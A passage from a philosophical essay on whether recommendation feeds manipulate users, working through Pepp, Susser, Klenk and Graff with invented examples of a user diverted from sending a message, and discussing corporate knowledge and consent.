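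Whether the axe video meets the condition depends on which influence we mean. Its tendency to hold attention helps explain its position, since predicted viewing time supplied 6 of its 6.46 points in the earlier example. But the company could argue that making people forget their errands is only a side effect.

Suppose half of the video's viewers have nothing else to do and watch for an average of 0.6 minutes. The other half forget an errand and watch for an average of 2.4 minutes, which gives the overall average of 1.5 minutes in that example. If the second half had remembered their errands and left after 0.1 minutes, the overall average would have been 0.35. With its other predictions unchanged, the video would have scored 1.86, and the friend's photo would have ranked first with 2.10. On these invented figures, the video ranks first partly because it makes people forget their errands, even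 though nobody measured forgetting. A company could check for this by training the ranking system only on visits in which people had come to browse and seeing how the ranking changed.

Meeting the condition isn't enough to make something manipulative. A feed may harmlessly recommend a documentary about bridges because people like Maya tend to enjoy it. Pepp and colleagues suggest combining their condition with an account of harmful influence, such as Anne Barnhill's. On her account, manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways typically not in their interest. Forgetting a waiting friend would probably qualify, but spending twenty minutes on videos after opening the app to relax would not.

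The table applies the four accounts to the video and to Leo's message, assuming that the company wanted only longer visits.

| What manipulation requires | Axe video | Leo's message |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, hidden influence that exploits a weakness (Susser and others) | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| An attempt to lead someone away from ideals (Noggle, 1996) | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
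| An aim to influence, without caring whether the method reveals reasons (Klenk) | Manipulation, if the company would have used the ranking anyway | Not manipulation |
| A tendency to influence that partly explains the feature's presence (Pepp and others) | Meets this condition, if forgetting helped the video to the top | Fails this condition |

Pepp and colleagues find it more promising to ask which concept of manipulation would be most useful, and they don't insist that their condition captures what people already mean by the word. One purpose of the concept is to help prevent harmful influence, so it makes sense to look for sources that exert it repeatedly. They also point out that regulators would find it hard to judge people's intentions fairly, but could more easily examine an influence and what sustains it.

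### Users who know how the feed works

Of the four accounts, only the one by Susser and colleagues requires the influence to be hidden. Klenk tests this requirement with Marianne, an invented Twitter user and moderate Republican. She believes the algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and she knows the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still feels more resentful of the left every time she closes the app. Klenk thinks she has been manipulated. Ashton and Franklin also reject the requirement. They agree with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who think people can be manipulated even when they are aware of the influence and understand how it works.

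Susser and colleagues reply that people are under many influences but don't feel constantly manipulated, because they can usually take these influences into account when they decide what to do. Once Marianne knows what the radicals are trying to do, she can discount their posts. On this view, open temptation is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence.

They could also say that Marianne knows less than she thinks. She understands in general how her feed works, but she may not notice how a particular post is affecting her as she reads it, so the influence would still be hidden when it mattered. This is a fair point about many users.

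Manipulation isn't always hidden. In an example from Moti Gorin that Klenk quotes, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk. On a bad day she gives in, and she later loses the promotion. She knew his aim and method all along, but it would be strange to say that he hadn't manipulated her.

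Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, then whether it has taken place depends on whether the victim finds out. A victim who discovered the influence by luck would not count as manipulated, and people might start to think that victims have a duty to be more alert. Governments might then prefer educating the public to restraining companies, because education is politically easier.

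This objection is weaker than the example of the alcoholic's colleague, who succeeds in manipulating the alcoholic without hiding anything. Deceiving someone also depends on whether she believes the lie, but that doesn't make gullible people responsible for other people's lies. Susser and colleagues can likewise distinguish attempted manipulation, which they too would condemn, from successful manipulation.

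Secrecy is therefore better understood as one way to stop people from defending themselves, and catching them at a weak moment is another. If Maya's app put a notice on the axe video that read "People like you find this hard to stop watching", she would have a better chance of resisting it, but if she still couldn't stop, the notice wouldn't make the influence innocent.

### Wrongful risk without a manipulator

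It might help to ask whether Maya's behaviour was manipulated, rather than whether the company acted manipulatively. Klenk points out in the 2022 chapter that these are separate questions. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can contribute to an injustice whether or not it has intentions. But to apply this to Maya's twenty minutes, we would first need to know whether the feed had treated her unjustly.

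Graff's "autonomy risk view" holds that online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained from it. Graff leaves open whether to call such influence manipulation. On this view, the wrong is a kind of negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whether or not it wanted this to happen.

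Graff considers Pepp and colleagues' condition a step in the right direction, but doubts that anyone can reliably explain why a complex learning system showed a particular item. This objection seems too strong. A company can change the weight on viewing time and see whether the axe video drops down the feed, without understanding everything inside the model. Still, Graff's view requires less understanding of the system, because a company can know that its feed puts people at risk without being able to explain any single recommendation.

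We also don't need proof that a particular person was harmed. Exposing workers to asbestos is wrong even if nobody can tell which of them will become ill, or whether the asbestos caused a given worker's cancer. But we know that asbestos raises the rate of cancer across a group of workers, and Graff's argument still lacks equivalent evidence. Most studies of diverted visits have had no comparison with what people would have done without the feed, so they can't measure its effect on autonomy across a group of users.

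### Novels and shop windows

Taken literally, Graff's two conditions might seem to make wrongdoers of a publisher who prints a gripping thriller and a baker who puts cakes in the window. The publisher can predict that the thriller will keep some readers up past midnight, and could decide not to print it. The baker can predict that some passers-by will break their diets. The account by Pepp and colleagues faces a similar problem, since cliffhangers are in thrillers because they keep people reading.

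Graff's view already has some limits. It concerns only substantial losses of autonomy, which a single late night or cake hardly causes. It also holds only "other things being equal," so benefits can outweigh the risk, and a great novel may be worth some lost sleep.

Graff adds that feeds, unlike everyday influences, can target individual weaknesses. A thriller has the same words for every reader, and the baker can't rearrange the window for someone who has had a bad day. Personalisation matters because it makes a feed more likely to divert people from their plans, not because it is wrong in itself. An unpersonalised list of popular videos that diverted just as many people would be just as risky.

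People's original purpose also matters. Someone who opens a thriller wants it to grip her, but Maya opened the app to send a message. This distinguishes the feed from the novel, but not from the baker's window, since most people who pass the window weren't planning to buy cake.

The second condition would be more useful if it were stricter. As it stands, it excludes very little, because almost anyone could refrain from almost anything. Negligence normally means failing to take reasonable care, not failing to remove every risk. The housing company has to repair a cracked beam, but it doesn't have to demolish its buildings. For influence, we could ask whether a modest change would have greatly reduced the risk without destroying what people value.

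The publisher could protect readers' sleep only by making the thriller duller, and the baker could protect customers' diets only by hiding the cakes. Maya's app, however, could open on her inbox and keep the videos one tap away, and she would lose almost nothing she wanted from it. The company might lose some advertising income, which is a real cost, but it would not excuse every risk to users, however large.

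### What the company knew

On Graff's view, a company is at fault if it "either knew or should have known" of the risk. A company's knowledge depends largely on what it measures. In 2017 *The Australian* published details of an internal Facebook document, according to which the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements, but Susser and colleagues note that it did not deny being able to. Such an ability makes it harder for a company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen when its users would be vulnerable, though the document doesn't show that Facebook exploited anyone.

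Suppose Maya's company tests two opening screens on people who have come to send a message, with 10,000 people in each group. When the app opens on the inbox, 9,200 people send their message. When it opens on a video, 7,800 do, and visits are 30% longer. Before the test, the company could sincerely say it never meant to stop anyone from writing to a friend. If it chooses the video screen after seeing the results, it knows that people will send about 1,400 fewer messages for every 10,000 such visits.

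The company may still not intend the loss, and would perhaps be happy if people both watched the videos and sent their messages. Philosophers often distinguish harms people intend from harms they foresee and accept. If manipulation requires an intention to exploit a weakness, this distinction might clear the company. On Graff's view it makes little difference, because the company knew of the risk and could have chosen the other screen.

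A standard based on knowledge alone would give companies a reason not to look for side effects. If Maya's company measured only visit length, it would learn that the video screen worked well but learn nothing about the messages. A "should have known" standard also covers risks that a company could easily have checked, but it doesn't make companies liable for every surprise. Few people would have predicted that the Chinese sleep reminders would increase night-time use by about 15%. A platform that had seen this result and ran the same campaign again would have known the risk and could be held liable.

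Responsibility also depends on who could have checked the combined effect of the changes. The employee who removed the reminder about drafts may not have known what the other teams were doing. The company could see that effect, so most of the responsibility belongs to it and to the managers who decide what it measures.

### What users agreed to

The company might answer that Maya accepted its terms and could have left at any time. Users do have some control over such influence, and *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* uses evidence on targeted advertising and attention to challenge the common argument that they have little or none. If Maya knows that the app distracts her and never tries the settings that would help, she bears some of the responsibility for her unsent message. But the company is still responsible for its share, just as a pedestrian's carelessness doesn't excuse a speeding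 driver.

When Maya signed up, she knew that the app would recommend videos and consented to that, so she can't reasonably complain each time one appears. It is less clear that she consented to recommendations getting in the way of what she had come to do. If she asks Leo to tell her about good films, that doesn't give him permission to interrupt her while she is calling a doctor.

What she agreed to also depends on what she could have known. She wouldn't learn from terms that mention "personalised content" that the system favours videos that make people forget their errands, so she can hardly have accepted that risk. The company may not know about it either.

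People can normally also withdraw their consent, but this is hard to do in the middle of a diversion. Once Maya has forgotten her message, the freedom to close the app helps her little, because she doesn't remember why she would want to. Leaving the service for good would be a more reliable way to refuse. But if her friends make all their plans there, leaving would mean giving up much of her social life, so her decision to stay would be poor evidence that she accepts the videos.

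The app does not need explicit consent for every clip. Someone who opens it to be entertained has agreed to be absorbed for a while, as a thriller reader has. Maya could agree in the same way by sending her message and then tapping a button that asks for something to watch. That would cover the axe video that evening, but not one that appears the next morning before she has typed anything.
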